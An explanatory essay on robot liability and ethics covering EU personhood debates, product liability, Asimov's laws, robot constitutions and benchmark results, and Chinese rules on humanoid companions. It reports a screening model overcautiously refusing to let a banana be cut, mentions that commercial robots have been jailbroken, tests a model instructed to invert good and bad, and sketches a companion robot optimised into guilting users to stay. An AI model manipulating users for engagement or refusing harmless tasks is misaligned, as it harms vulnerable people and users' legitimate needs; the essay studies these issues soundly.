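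In April 2018 more than 150 experts in robotics, AI, law and ethics from 14 European countries sent the Commission an open letter opposing legal personhood for robots. They thought that the Parliament, partly influenced by science fiction, had overrated what robots could do and misunderstood their unpredictability. They also considered the existing legal models of personhood. A robot with the status of a natural person would acquire human rights, such as a right to dignity or to pay. A company is a legal person too, but humans represent and direct it, and a trust needs a human trustee.

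The comparison with companies does less damage to the case for electronic personhood than the signatories supposed. Supporters could have accepted a human manager for every robot, because they wanted a legal entity that could hold money and owe debts. But if humans must fund and manage that entity anyway, the law could require them to pay directly.

Bryson worried that people so readily see something human in robots that they might blame a machine for damage caused by bad manufacture or operation. A manufacturer could take advantage of this. She also argued against building robots that are persons in a moral sense, because somebody would own them and owning persons is wrong. That argument does not apply to a purely financial status like a company's, because people can own a company without wronging it.

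The Commission never proposed electronic personhood. In November 2019 an expert group it had set up concluded that liability law did not need it, since harm from even fully autonomous technology can generally be attributed to existing persons or organisations. The Parliament adopted the same view in October 2020 and asked instead for strict liability (liability without proof of fault) for operators of high-risk AI systems.

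The EU changed the rules for manufacturers but did not adopt that regime for operators. Its new Product Liability Directive, which it passed in October 2024, covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and several of its provisions bear directly on robots that learn:

- Software counts as a product, including AI software.
- In deciding whether a product is defective, a court must consider the effect of its ability to go on learning after the sale.
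- A manufacturer that can still send updates cannot escape by showing that a software defect arose later.
- A court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses.

EU lawmakers added in the preamble to the Product Liability Directive that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. This answers the Parliament's first premise without giving the robot any new status. A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to prove fault against others, such as businesses that use AI systems. The Commission withdrew it in 2025, leaving such claims largely to national law.

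### An injury that everyone denies causing

Suppose a care home leases a robot that lifts patients. One company built the robot, another supplied the software that lets it learn from each lift, and a leasing firm owns it. Over four months, the robot learns to lift faster because staff seldom correct quick lifts. One morning a patient stiffens in fright, the robot keeps pulling, and her shoulder breaks. Her losses come to €60,000.

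Each party has a defense. The maker says the robot passed its tests and lifted slowly when it left the factory. The software supplier says its program learned as the contract described, from lifts the supplier never saw. The care home followed a manual that did not mention checking what the robot had learned, and the leasing firm has never touched the machine.

In another hypothetical case, a law on electronic persons requires the firms to give each robot a €40,000 fund and releases them from further liability in return. The patient's position depends heavily on which rules apply.

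| Rules | What the patient must show | Who pays | When she loses out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | Somebody's carelessness caused the injury | The careless person or firm | Everybody took reasonable care |
| 1985 product directive | A defect in the robot caused the injury | The maker | The maker shows that the defect probably arose after the sale |
| 2024 product directive | The same, with help from disclosure and presumptions | The maker, and the software supplier if its software was defective | There was no defect, or nobody could have discovered it |
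| Electronic person | The robot caused the injury | The robot, up to €40,000 | Her losses exceed the fund, here by €20,000 |

If the EPSRC group's register existed, she could use it to find the leasing firm, and through that firm the care home and the maker. Under the 2024 directive she could then claim the whole €60,000 from the maker, which would have to settle with the software supplier afterwards. The maker could not defend itself by showing that the robot had once lifted slowly if it could still update the robot. A black box of the kind Veruggio's contributors wanted would show how the lifts had changed.

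The care home is harder to hold liable, because it provides a service and did not make the robot. If two nurses had reported rough lifts the week before and the manager had ignored them, the home would be at fault. Otherwise her claim would depend on the country's law. In 2011 the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of a patient burned by a faulty heated mattress at a hospital in Besançon. It decided that France could make the hospital pay even if the hospital was not at fault, as long as the manufacturer could still be sued.

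Treating the robot as a product works less well when the parties disagree about whether it was defective. Boddington (2017), in *EPSRC principles of robotics*, observes that whether a robot counts as safe depends on how its task is described. The robot did its job for four months without trouble if the task was to raise a cooperative patient from a bed, but a robot that pulls against resistance is plainly defective if the task was to help frightened people with stiff joints. A maker has a strong incentive to describe the task narrowly in the manual, so the court should look at what the company's salespeople promised the care home.

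Also, nobody in this case had a duty to inspect what the robot had learned. *A Road Map for Responsible Robotics*, from the Spanish AI research institute IIIA-CSIC, extends responsibility over five phases of a robot's life, with independent verification before deployment and accountability for later changes to its software or hardware. China's 2026 proposal for humanoids also spreads responsibility beyond the manufacturer. If the care home had been required to test the robot's lifts every month, and the software supplier to provide the test, the results might have revealed the habit before the robot broke anyone's shoulder.

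Electronic personhood could get the patient her €40,000 within weeks, because she would not need to find out which of four firms was responsible. But it would weaken the maker's reason to prevent the next injury. Suppose the company expects ten more injuries of this size unless it limits how far the robot can change its own lifting speed, and that the limit would cost €500,000 to develop. Under product liability it faces claims of €600,000, so the limit is worth building. If the robots pay from funds that the firms have already filled, the same ten injuries cost the maker nothing more in damages. The maker would then have no legal incentive to build the limit, though it might still do so to protect its reputation.

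Lawmakers could increase the fund, or require insurance with premiums that rise after each injury. Either change would repair much of the scheme without making the robot a legal person. Cars are property, and insurance for them has been compulsory for decades.

Insurance of this kind would also cover a case in which product liability may leave the patient with nothing. If the robot had learned no bad habit, and injured one patient in 100,000 lifts where human carers injure three, a court might well find it as safe as anyone is entitled to expect, and therefore not defective. A no-fault insurance scheme could still pay her the full €60,000 for the same broken shoulder, with the care home paying the premium as part of the price of using the robot.

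## Ethical rules written into the machine

Insurance pays for a broken shoulder after the fact. Many people would rather have a robot that refuses to break it, and the best-known idea for getting one is much older than roboethics. In his 1942 story "Runaround", the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov set out three laws for robots:

1. A robot must not injure a human, or let one come to harm by doing nothing.
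2. A robot must obey human orders, unless an order conflicts with the first law.
3. A robot must protect itself, unless that conflicts with the first two laws.

Asimov got his plots from the ways these laws go wrong. In "Runaround", a robot called Speedy is ordered to fetch fuel from a dangerous place on Mercury. The second law makes it approach and the third makes it retreat, so it runs in circles until a human deliberately walks into the same danger and the first law overrides the other two.

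### An old man on the stairs

Suppose the man the humanoid helps out of bed wants to walk downstairs alone to fetch his newspaper. He tells the robot to stay where it is, but his daughter has told it never to let him use the stairs by himself. He has about a one in 200 chance of falling.

The first law does not define "harm". If a man falls on the stairs, that is plainly harm, but so is a bruised arm if the robot holds him back, and so perhaps is the slow loss of strength if he never climbs stairs. A programmer would have to decide, without guidance from the law, how much each of these counts and whether a small chance of a broken hip outweighs the certainty of a bruise.

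The clause forbidding a robot to let people come to harm through inaction makes the problem worse. If a man might fall on the stairs, the robot has to stop him from using them. By the same reasoning, it has to take away his butter, then leave the house to help his ninety-year-old neighbour, who also has stairs. Someone is always coming to harm somewhere, so the clause sets no limit on what the robot must do.

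The father and daughter also give the robot contradictory orders, and the second law does not rank one human's orders above another's. If the first law already requires the robot to stop the father, neither order matters, and a grown man can never overrule his own robot about risks to himself. If it does not, the robot has no way to choose between the orders.

Someone could amend the laws by adding that competent adults decide for themselves. That rule is sensible, but adding it is also a decision about medical ethics and family authority, and whoever makes that decision should be accountable for it.

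### The laws that Murphy and Woods proposed instead

In 2009 two engineers, Robin Murphy of Texas A&M University and David Woods of Ohio State University, published three alternatives to Asimov's laws of robotics. Woods complained in Ohio State University's *Want Responsible Robotics?* (2009) that "our cultural view of robots has always been anti-people, pro-robot". Asimov had made the robot responsible for safety, but Murphy and Woods wanted to return that responsibility to the people who design and deploy robots. The EPSRC principles soon took the same position.

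| Asimov's law | Murphy and Woods's alternative | On the stairs |
|---|---|---|
| Do not injure people or let them come to harm | People may not deploy a robot unless they and the robot, as one working system, meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics | The maker tests the robot on stairs before selling it for homes that have them |
| Obey people | A robot must respond to people as their roles require | The man decides about his own walk, his daughter may ask for a call if he falls, and a hacker gets nothing |
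| Protect yourself | A robot needs enough autonomy to protect itself, provided that it hands over control smoothly | A robot with a failing knee warns the man to take the rail before it stops supporting him |

*Bridging the Ethical Gap* (IEEE Computer Society, 2016), a later reply, objects that both sets of laws assume a robot can make moral decisions. This is unfair to the first alternative law, which is addressed only to people, but it is a good objection to the second, because a robot that responds to people according to their roles has to tell an owner from a guest and judge what each may ask for.

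### How a robot constitution works

In 2009 nobody could have installed either set of laws. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, recall the complaint of roboticists that year about Asimov's laws: "they are in English – how the heck do you program that?" Language models removed this obstacle, since they take instructions in English. A robot constitution uses them roughly as follows:

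1. People write rules in ordinary language, or have a model draft them.
2. The robot's software puts the rules at the start of the prompt, the text that the planning model receives before it answers.
3. A second model turns the camera image into a description of the scene.
4. The planning model proposes tasks that suit the scene and the rules.
5. In a separate step, a model compares each proposed task with the rules and either accepts it or rejects it with a reason.
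6. Only accepted tasks go on to the software that moves the arm.

The written rules affect which tasks the model proposes and accepts, making a bad plan less likely, but they do not physically restrain the robot. A force limit in a joint does, because it stops the arm regardless of the plan.

*AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version built by Google DeepMind. Over seven months, 53 one-armed robots on wheels collected 77,000 trials in four office buildings, mostly choosing their own tasks. Their constitution began with an edited version of Asimov's laws. The researchers cut the clause against allowing harm through inaction because the robots could do so little. They ranked self-protection above obedience because people were more likely to ask for something that would damage a robot than the reverse. They also added much more concrete rules: no tasks involving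 people or animals, nothing sharp or electrical, nothing heavier than a book, and nothing that needs two arms. In one example, the screening model should reject a proposal to put a new jug in the water cooler because the jug is too heavy.

To test the rules, the researchers set up five scenes with people, sharp objects and lifelike toy animals. Only 9 of 50 proposed tasks were both safe and feasible without any rules, compared with 35 of 50 when the planner's prompt included them. When the screening model also had the rules, 30 tasks passed screening, but 5 of them were still unsuitable.

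Screening worked best on blatant cases. When the researchers prompted the planner to propose harmful tasks, the screening model with the constitution caught 34 of 36 unsuitable ones. In a sample of 259 ordinary proposals, it caught only 17 of 31 unsuitable tasks and wrongly rejected 28 others. Human operators refused all 14 that it missed. Ahn and colleagues also used physical safeguards and supervision. The robots paused if the force on a joint passed a threshold, each had a physical stop button, a supervisor kept them in sight unless barriers enclosed their workspace, and staff removed dangerous objects beforehand. The safety of those seven months is therefore poor evidence of what the written rules would have achieved alone.

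### Asking a model what a robot should do

Sermanet and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, built a larger test called ASIMOV. It covers what they call semantic safety, the many pieces of common sense that no safety standard lists, such as not putting a soft toy on a hot stove. For some questions, one model suggests a dangerous change to a photograph of a home or office, such as adding a chainsaw to a table, and another model edits the picture. Other questions come from the records of about 100 US hospital emergency departments, and a third group are dilemmas, some from science fiction. Each question gives the model being tested a situation and an instruction, for example that a recycling robot should ignore the child beside it and crush the rubbish. People labelled 1,140 instructions as desirable or undesirable, and the score is the share of the model's answers that match their labels.

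In the same process, a model wrote a rule to prevent the accident in each dangerous scene, such as never pointing a running chainsaw at a living being. Software merged the rules and dropped duplicates. A model then looked for cases that a rule handled badly and amended the rule to cover them. Asimov's first law, for example, would forbid life-saving surgery because it injures the patient, so the model amended the law to require minimising harm.

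The researchers used the model Gemini 1.5 Pro to compare 339 constitutions, and ran each test twice. In the second run, they told the model to treat good as bad while still obeying its constitution, to see how much the rules could help if the model itself had gone wrong.

| Rules | Origin | Match with people, normal run | Match, reversed run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | Human | 85.1% | 65.1% |
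| Nine principles from Anthropic | Human | 86.4% | 69.8% |
| Two lines about a good person, amended once | Human, then model | 88.8% | 61.3% |
| 128 rules, amended ten times | Model | 87.7% | 80.9% |

In the normal run, a constitution improves on the 83.6% for a model without rules by about four points. Comparing that 83.6% with the paper's headline figure of 84.3% makes the gain look negligible, because 84.3% is the average of the whole last row, not the result of the normal run alone.

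Even a four-point gain may overstate how much a constitution helps. A model with a constitution had to say whether an instruction broke the rules, while a model without one had to say whether the instruction was undesirable, which is vaguer. Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge that this put the model without rules at a disadvantage. The best of 339 constitutions tested on one set of questions will also owe some of its score to luck. Gemini 1.5 Pro helped write the questions, wrote the generated rules and then answered the questions. The rules may therefore suit these questions better than they would suit a robot's work in a kitchen.

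In the normal run, most of the judgement comes from the model. The constitution "Do no harm" scored 86.3%, though it is too short to teach a model about specific dangers such as chainsaws. On the hospital questions, Asimov's laws slightly lowered Gemini's score, from 89.7% to 87.6%, while six generated rules raised it to 94.7%. Amending the rules did not always help either. After ten rounds of amendments, the score for Asimov's laws fell from 85.1% to 81.5%.

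Generated rules have a much clearer advantage in the reversed run. Long, specific constitutions held up where short ones failed, because a model can detect that leaving a fenced area breaks a rule against leaving it without having any idea of goodness. But the highest-scoring constitution is about 298,000 characters, the length of a short novel, and few buyers or inspectors would read it. A constitution of 32 rules, at about 12,500 characters, scored 85.8% and 78.9%. It looks like the better choice for a home robot, since somebody could check it in 15 minutes.

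### From a good score to a safe home

At 87.7% agreement, a home robot facing twenty decisions a day as awkward as those in the test would judge two or three of them differently from most people. Most household decisions are easier than the test questions, and some of the errors would only be annoying. In a live demonstration, the checking model refused to let anyone cut a banana because it classed the banana as fragile. But the score measures only the robot's judgment of a hazard. The robot also has to notice the hazard, know what its own body can do, act in time and move as it planned.

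*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) tested several of these links separately with ASIMOV-2.0, the successor to the first benchmark. The best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic identified the most likely injury in a written scene 92.3% of the time on average. When models had to judge how a proposed action would affect the danger, the top score was 74%. All three model families did worse when they had to recognise the danger in a video rather than a written description. Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimates of the last moment at which a robot might have prevented an injury were off by 0.75 seconds on average, more than twice the time it takes to fall half a metre.

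The models did worst at respecting the robot's physical limits. Jindal and colleagues gave them rules such as a maximum load of 10 kilograms per arm, showed them a picture and asked which objects the robot could safely handle. The models broke the stated limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases, even though the rules were short and exact and didn't rely on a vague term like "harm". A robot that can't tell what it can lift is dangerous around sick people, even if it answers questions about ethics well.

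These figures describe models from September 2025, and newer ones may well do better. All the models improved when they had more computing time to reason before answering, and models that the researchers trained to reason about physical limits beat the rest. In July 2026 the company released Gemini Robotics ER 2, a model for planning robot actions. IT Brief UK reports that the company calls it its safest robotics model yet on ASIMOV-2.0. Google DeepMind (2026) also introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, which comes closer to testing how a model acts. According to the newsletter *Gemini Robotics ER 2 Explained*, it tests whether a model refuses unsafe commands to the robot's motion software and asks a human for help when it should.

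Outside researchers doubt that such tests go far enough. Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiSafety*, argue that rule-following and yes-or-no questions do not adequately show whether a model understands hazards and makes safe decisions. Of their own 1,632 tasks, 540 follow a situation over a longer stretch. The survey *From bits to atoms* (2026) adds that resetting a scene after each attempt does not prove that a robot could recover physically. In the bedroom, nobody can reset the scene once the man is on the floor. *ARC* (2026) calls ASIMOV-Agentic necessary but insufficient, because the test does not certify a whole system or settle what a particular robot may do at a particular site. *ARC* proposes its own certification scheme, which gives it a reason to find fault with existing tests, but the point is sound. A family might reasonably let the robot lift the man in his bedroom and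 forbid it to touch him on the stairs, and they could not learn from a general score whether it would keep to that.

All of this assumes that nobody is trying to defeat the rules, but researchers have already jailbroken commercial robots. Sermanet and colleagues therefore propose a separate, protected "safety brain" that would check every command before it reached the robot's body. They did not build the complete system, and they warn that a constitution alone is not enough.

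### What written rules add to a maker's duties

People can read and change a constitution, which is its main advantage over a model's unwritten common sense. One generated rule prohibited the robot from touching door handles without adult supervision, which would be absurd in most homes but might be right in a hospital. Someone who knows the building can decide whether to keep the rule. A regulator could require makers to publish the rules, test each new version and record who changed what.

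The reasons a screening model gives for its decisions could also help after an accident. If the lifting robot in the care home had logged every lift it checked against a rule on patients who resist, the injured woman's lawyer would know where to start. Someone would still need to check the log against the robot's sensor data, because a model's stated reason may not be the real cause of its action.

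None of this replaces the force limit, the tested way of stopping or the person who can step in, and it doesn't settle who decides whether the man may use his own stairs. A maker might try to use the constitution as a defence by arguing that it told the robot never to pull against resistance. A court should reject that argument, because if the robot pulled anyway, the broken rule is evidence of a defect.

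## Human oversight, disclosure and limits on attachment in humanoid robots

In February 2025, an H1 humanoid robot made by Unitree walked up to the crowd barrier at a Chinese lantern festival and lurched at an elderly woman, nearly headbutting her. Viewers of the video argued about whether the robot had attacked her or tripped. In a ScienceAlert article, Carl Strathearn and Emilia Sobolewska of Edinburgh Napier University wrote that this argument missed the practical problem, which is that a person often steers such machines by remote control and no law on walking robots sets rules for the operator.

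### Who asked for rules

Strathearn and Sobolewska wanted governments to restrict who may operate a walking robot and where, such as by banning drunk operators and keeping robots out of crowded, confined spaces. They asked for padding, fewer gaps that can trap fingers, and lights or sounds that signal what a robot is about to do. Operators would need training and a system that detects when their attention drifts. The public would need to learn which robots move on their own and which are controlled remotely. These measures suit a robot that somebody operates, but they have little bearing on one that lives with a person, talks to them all day and remembers what they said.

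UBTECH launched the U1, a lifelike humanoid for emotional companionship, on 30 June 2026. Four days later, the China Humanoid Robotics Committee of 100 and the China Machinery Industry Federation called for ethical boundaries on companion robots. China Daily reports that UBTECH had by then taken more than 13,000 pre-orders, over ten times the number of full-size humanoids it sold in 2025. The cheapest version, which has only half a torso, cost 119,800 yuan (about $17,600). Buyers can cancel pre-orders, but 13,000 is about an eighth of the humanoids that officials expected China to build in all of 2026. The country produced more than 40,000 in the first half of the year, according to Global Times.

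UBTECH told its critics that its robots were "not boyfriends, girlfriends or partners" and, correctly, that national policy encouraged emotional companionship. *关于开展智能养老服务机器人结对攻关与场景应用试点工作的通知*, a notice from China's industry and civil affairs ministries, describes a pilot that pairs developers with care providers from 2025 to 2027. Its intended uses include dementia care and emotional companionship, and developers must try each home robot in at least 200 households for at least six months. The industry ministry is therefore promoting companion robots while proposing to limit how attached people become to them.

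A third appeal came from academics. In *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots*, a review in *Science Robotics*, Frey, Mattamala and colleagues (2026) argue that legged robots mostly raise the same ethical issues as other robots, but that some become more pressing because of where people will use them. One co-author, the philosopher Robert Sparrow, doubts whether anyone has asked older people if they want robots to care for them. In Monash University's *Ethical frameworks must evolve alongside advancements in legged robots*, he wonders what happens to people who rely on a robot for comfort if it breaks down, and whether a robot companion makes lonely people less inclined to seek out others. He also objects to a small and unrepresentative group of engineers changing how people live without a public mandate. Frey, Mattamala and colleagues want legislation to reflect such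 concerns directly, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Challenges facing the next generation of legged robots*.

The Edinburgh roboticists and the Chinese industry bodies assumed that people would share their lives with these machines. Sparrow's question about a mandate comes before the questions they raised, and it is not put to the public in any of the Chinese texts that followed.

### Guidance, proposals and law in China

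The table gives the status of China's rules for humanoids in early December 2026.

| Text | Date | Status | What it means for a home robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai guidelines for humanoids | July 2024 | Guidance | Robots must not threaten people's security, and makers should train users |
| Standard system for humanoids and embodied AI | February 2026 | Plan for future standards | Nothing directly, until someone writes the standards |
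| Measures on AI ethics review | April 2026 | In force on trial | Developers submit projects to an ethics committee |
| Measures on human-like AI interaction | July 2026 | Binding | Providers must guard against emotional dependence |
| Measures on robot identity codes | November 2026 | Proposal | Every robot gets its own code |
| Ethical guidelines for robot research | 30 November 2026 | Guidance | Visible robot identity, human takeover, no design for attachment |
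| Ethics standard for humanoids | 2 December 2026 | Proposal to start drafting a binding standard | Similar limits, as a condition of sale |

China's measures on human-like interaction are the strictest rules already in force. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, by the lawyers 段, 王 and colleagues (2026), describes them as the first to treat emotional inducement by human-like AI as the central risk. Children under 14 need a parent's consent and nobody under 18 may have a virtual partner, according to TRT Haber's *Çin, insanların robotlara aşık olmasını önlemek için yeni kurallar hazırladı*. Geo News' *China drafts strict regulations for AI services that engage users emotionally* (2025) reports that a December 2025 draft would have required providers to assess each user's dependence and intervene when someone showed signs of addiction. Regulators had chatbots in mind, though the measures probably also cover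 a robot that talks through a cloud service. But a robot with arms in someone's bedroom raises problems that rules for an app do not cover.

A subcommittee of China's National Science and Technology Ethics Committee wrote the guidelines of 30 November, and the science ministry published them. They rest on five principles:

1. People come first, and robots should increase their well-being.
2. Robots must be safe and controllable, under human oversight.
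3. Developers must protect privacy and collect only the data they need.
4. Robots should be fair, accessible and inclusive.
5. People remain responsible, and others must be able to trace failures to them.

These guidelines are addressed to researchers and developers and are not law, but the ethics review measures could give them some force. The draft of those measures, in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, required companies and universities that develop AI to set up or hire an ethics review committee. A committee reviewing a robot project needs criteria, and these guidelines are the obvious ones to use.

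The industry ministry's proposal could reach further because companies must comply with a mandatory national standard. *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026) reports that the public had from 3 to 9 December to comment on it and eight other proposed standards, on subjects such as electrical and mechanical safety. Drafting may take up to 18 months, so the ethics standard is unlikely to be ready before mid-2028. At the 2026 production rate, Chinese factories will have built another 150,000 humanoids by then.

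The draft measures on identity codes would direct manufacturers to follow a voluntary national standard, making it binding in practice, according to IT之家's *工信部就机器人“身份证”暂行办法征求意见，全品类机器人“一机一码*. More than 28,000 Chinese humanoids already had codes by May 2026. An injured patient could use such a code as they would the register that the EPSRC group wanted.

### What oversight, disclosure and dependence mean

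Human oversight is a person's real ability to understand, approve, interrupt and stop what a system does. Global Times reports that the November guidelines require people to be able to pause a robot, adjust or end its actions, and take control. The more independently a robot acts, the closer the supervision must be, according to IT之家's *我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发，明确以人为本等 5 项基本原则*. If a robot continues to learn, its developer must also state which decisions it makes alone and when a person must confirm.

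In a home, the robot might fetch a glass of water on its own, ask the man before washing him, and ask a nurse before changing the time of a pill. After a major update, the developer has to assess the risks again, because the old division between what the robot does alone and what needs approval may no longer be safe. The guidelines also tell developers to watch how learning affects supervision. Nobody did this in the care home whose robot had learned to lift too fast. Approval is the part of oversight that most easily becomes a formality, since a daughter who receives sixty requests a day on her phone will soon approve them without reading them.

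Disclosure means making sure people know they are dealing with a machine, in a form they can understand and early enough to affect what they do. The guidelines require a conspicuous sign of a robot's identity. They also forbid robots from hiding that they are machines or imitating humans in a way that could mislead people.

Accounts of the proposed mandatory standard differ on when the robot must disclose. In ABC Color's *China prepara límites al "acompañamiento emocional excesivo" de robots humanoides* (2026), it does so when switched on. Eastern Eye's *No romance without consent* adds periodic reminders, while the Chinese wording in the report by 周 and 张 calls for a continuous indication while the power is on. The difference is trivial for most adults, but only the continuous indication is useful to someone who forgets within minutes.

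A humanoid robot's body can also weaken the effect of a disclosure sign. Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Factors*, observe that people attribute intent and understanding to a machine that looks and moves like a person, even when it has little of either. They think a humanoid needs posture and gaze that people can read, but not a realistic face. Sharmita Dey, a roboticist at ETH Zurich, disagrees in Nautilus' *How to Build a Trustworthy Robot* (2026), saying that people will interact better with a robot the closer its appearance is to a human's. If she is right, disclosure may make those interactions worse, which gives manufacturers a motive to make the sign small.

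Emotional dependence is harder to define. A person is attached to a robot if its company comforts him and he would miss it. He is emotionally dependent on it if being without it, even briefly, causes him serious distress, or if he neglects other people or his own needs to be with it. The November guidelines make a similar distinction by requiring developers of companion robots to assess attachment, dependence and difficulty in leaving as separate risks. Developers must also give users a way to leave a conversation and to end the relationship.

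The guidelines forbid developers to optimise a model (adjust it to raise some score) for longer use or stronger attachment, but they do not forbid attachment itself. Attachment can become a goal by accident. Suppose a company wants users to talk to its robot more, so it scores each version of the software by the minutes of conversation on the following day. When one version says "sleep well" at night, users talk for an average of 40 minutes the next day. When another says "I'll be lonely until morning", they talk for an average of 55, so the company keeps the second version. If the company repeats this with hundreds of phrases, it ends up with a robot that makes people feel guilty for leaving, even though no employee asked for that.

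The guidelines would require the company to stop scoring the robot by minutes of use. The company could still score it by subscription renewals, which might well favour the same way of saying goodnight. An inspector therefore needs to test what the robot does when a user wants to leave, as well as read the company's statement of its goals.

### A companion for a man with dementia

The man the humanoid helps out of bed has developed dementia. He enjoys conversations but forgets them within minutes. The robot keeps him company, reminds him to drink and helps him wash.

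Officials proposed that users should confirm intimate contact, presumably with lifelike companions such as the U1 in mind. But washing is also intimate, and it may be the help a user needs most. Wendy Moyle, who directs a social robotics laboratory at Griffith University in Australia, says many people end up in care homes because they can no longer shower or dress alone, according to Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial y robots en residencias desafían la relación tradicional* (2026).

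Tapping "yes" is not consent if the person does not know what he is agreeing to. English law has a workable test in the Mental Capacity Act 2005, under which a person can make a decision if he can understand the relevant information, retain it long enough to decide, weigh it and communicate his choice. The test applies to each decision separately, so a man may well be able to decide whether he wants his back washed now, but not whether a company may store video from his home. Someone with legal authority to act for him, perhaps his daughter, should make the decision about the video, and the robot's camera should be off in the bathroom unless there is a strong reason to have it on.

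When a robot washes a man who is easily confused, asking before each of a dozen touches would bewilder him, but asking only at the start would ignore a change of mind. The robot should ask once, tell him what it is doing as it goes, and stop if he pulls away. His refusal counts even when he is too confused to give valid consent, and his daughter's approval should not allow the robot to continue. A human carer can judge whether an infected sore makes the wash urgent, and take over if it does.

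This only works if the robot recognises a refusal. Frey and colleagues list safe interaction and understanding people's intentions among the main challenges for humanoids in care. UBTECH claims that the U1 identifies more than 20 emotions with over 90% accuracy. A frightened man with dementia may express himself differently from the people whose data trained the model, and even if the figure holds for him, the robot could misread him nearly one time in ten. Until makers can show much better results with such users, a person should be within call during a wash.

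Disclosure becomes difficult when the user does not want it. Early in his illness, the man asks his daughter to give the robot the voice of his late wife, Ingrid, and to stop it from calling itself a robot. He knows that it is a machine and enjoys the pretence as he might enjoy a play. At this stage he already has the information that disclosure is meant to provide, and it is hard to see whom the pretence harms, but a strict continuous-notice rule would forbid it.

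A year later he asks the robot, in earnest, whether it is Ingrid, his late wife. Telling him that she is dead could make him grieve as if for the first time, and he might ask again tomorrow. Reminding him every ten minutes would mean 84 reminders in a 14-hour day, and each could shock him. But answering "yes" would now deceive him, and the voice he once chose knowingly helps to sustain the deception. His daughter's permission for the voice should therefore be reviewed as his memory fails. The robot can avoid raising the subject and invite him to talk about his wife. If he asks directly what it is, it should gently say that it is a robot, without telling him that Ingrid is dead. A visible mark on its body would affect him little and would let the new night nurse see that it is a robot.

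There is a reason to hold robots to a stricter rule than human carers, who sometimes tell a kind lie in this situation. A carer lies to one person on one occasion and can answer for it. A manufacturer that builds a robot able to pose as a dead spouse builds it for every customer, and could use it to pressure people into renewing their subscriptions.

The right to switch the robot off should depend on what the switch does:

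- Anyone within reach should be able to stop dangerous movement, provided that the robot can lower itself and the man safely.
- The man should be able to pause any activity by saying no, whatever his state of mind.
- Either he or his daughter should be able to turn off the emotional mode, but she should do so for his benefit and not to punish him.
- The manufacturer should be able to disable a dangerous function remotely, but not end the companionship without notice.

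The proposed standard would require a one-touch switch for the emotional mode. This suits a competent adult better than this man, who might press it by accident and find that the familiar voice has gone flat. The switch should be easy to reverse and should send a message to his daughter. If she decides the robot has become harmful, cutting it off suddenly may hurt him more than reducing its role over some weeks while visitors take its place.

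Robots may be shut down most abruptly when their maker runs out of money. When this happened to the US firm Embodied in late 2024, it told parents that Moxie, its talking robot for children, would soon stop working. A rule on withdrawing robots from users should therefore also bind companies that leave the market, for example by requiring several months' notice and software that can run without the company's servers.

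### The charge of paternalism

Critics of such limits can argue that adults are free to love whatever they like. People grow attached to dogs, television characters and cars, and no government agency judges whether those attachments are excessive. The limits would also fall hardest on people with few alternatives. Moyle calls social robots excellent, largely because people in residential care are so lonely. If the realistic choice is between a robot's company and no company, it is cruel to take the robot away in the name of human dignity.

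Attachment may also be part of how the care works. Paro, a furry robot seal, already comforts dementia patients, reminds them to drink and reports worrying changes to carers. Dey and her colleagues propose robots that would also learn about each person over time. In the example in Nautilus, a robot learns that 96-year-old Sally gets anxious in the evening, responds better to jokes than to reassurance, and accepts a reminder after a favourite song. Sally would probably become fonder of a robot that knew all this, and she might also drink more water. A rule that made developers avoid everything that increases attachment would remove what makes the robot useful to her.

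The November guidelines largely escape this objection because they restrict the developer's aims rather than Sally's feelings. The developer may have the robot learn her favourite song to get her to drink, even if she becomes fond of the robot as a result, but not to keep her talking. This also weakens the charge of paternalism, since the duty falls on a company with data from thousands of homes and a motive to keep people using its product. In an unregulated market, someone would still influence how much time Sally spends with the robot, and she would have no say in how they did it.

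The industry ministry's proposal would restrict "excessive" emotional companionship, but officials have yet to say what is excessive. According to TRT Haber, the limits cover friendly everyday contact as well as romance. A cap on hours would be a mistake, though it would be the simplest rule to draft. It would treat two widows who each talk to a robot for three hours a day the same, even if one still sees her friends five times a week and the other has stopped answering the door. The standard should require makers to look for signs of dependence, such as cancelled visits and skipped meals, and to respond by encouraging human contact before they restrict anything.

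Looking for those signs means watching people closely, and Sparrow fears that robots with cameras will put older people under surveillance in their own homes. Detecting dependence requires some data, but a robot could process most of it on board and tell the widow first. Her family and the company would then learn how often she has turned visitors away only if she agrees or is in danger.

One provision directly addresses the critics' concerns. The ministry wants basic companionship to remain available without a paywall, particularly for older people. Otherwise, a company could let a lonely man grow attached to a robot for six months and then charge him to keep talking to it. Manufacturers might respond by raising the price of the robot, but buyers can consider that price before they become attached.

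There is not yet enough evidence to settle the disagreement over whether companion robots isolate their users. A six-month household trial can show whether a man likes his robot and drinks more water, but it is too short to show whether his friends gradually stop calling because they assume he has company. This uncertainty is a reason to prefer limits that a regulator can easily loosen, such as the ban on designing robots to encourage attachment, over a prohibition on companion robots. It is also a reason to make manufacturers report what happens to users over several years.

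### The same robot in Europe and the United States

The Chinese ministry says no foreign government or international body has a comparable standard, according to Head Topics' *China Proposes First Mandatory Ethics Rules for Humanoid Robots*. This is true of standards specific to humanoids, but more general laws address some of the same issues.

In the EU, the AI Act requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious to a reasonably observant person. Under its preamble, providers should take account of people who are vulnerable because of age or disability, so a notice that is clear to most adults may not be enough for these users. The Act also bans AI that manipulates people or exploits their age or disability in ways likely to cause significant harm. A robot that talked a vulnerable user out of seeing a doctor might break this rule,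 but one that only made the user feel guilty about going to bed probably would not. The Chinese guidelines would forbid making that guilt a design goal, even without proof of harm.

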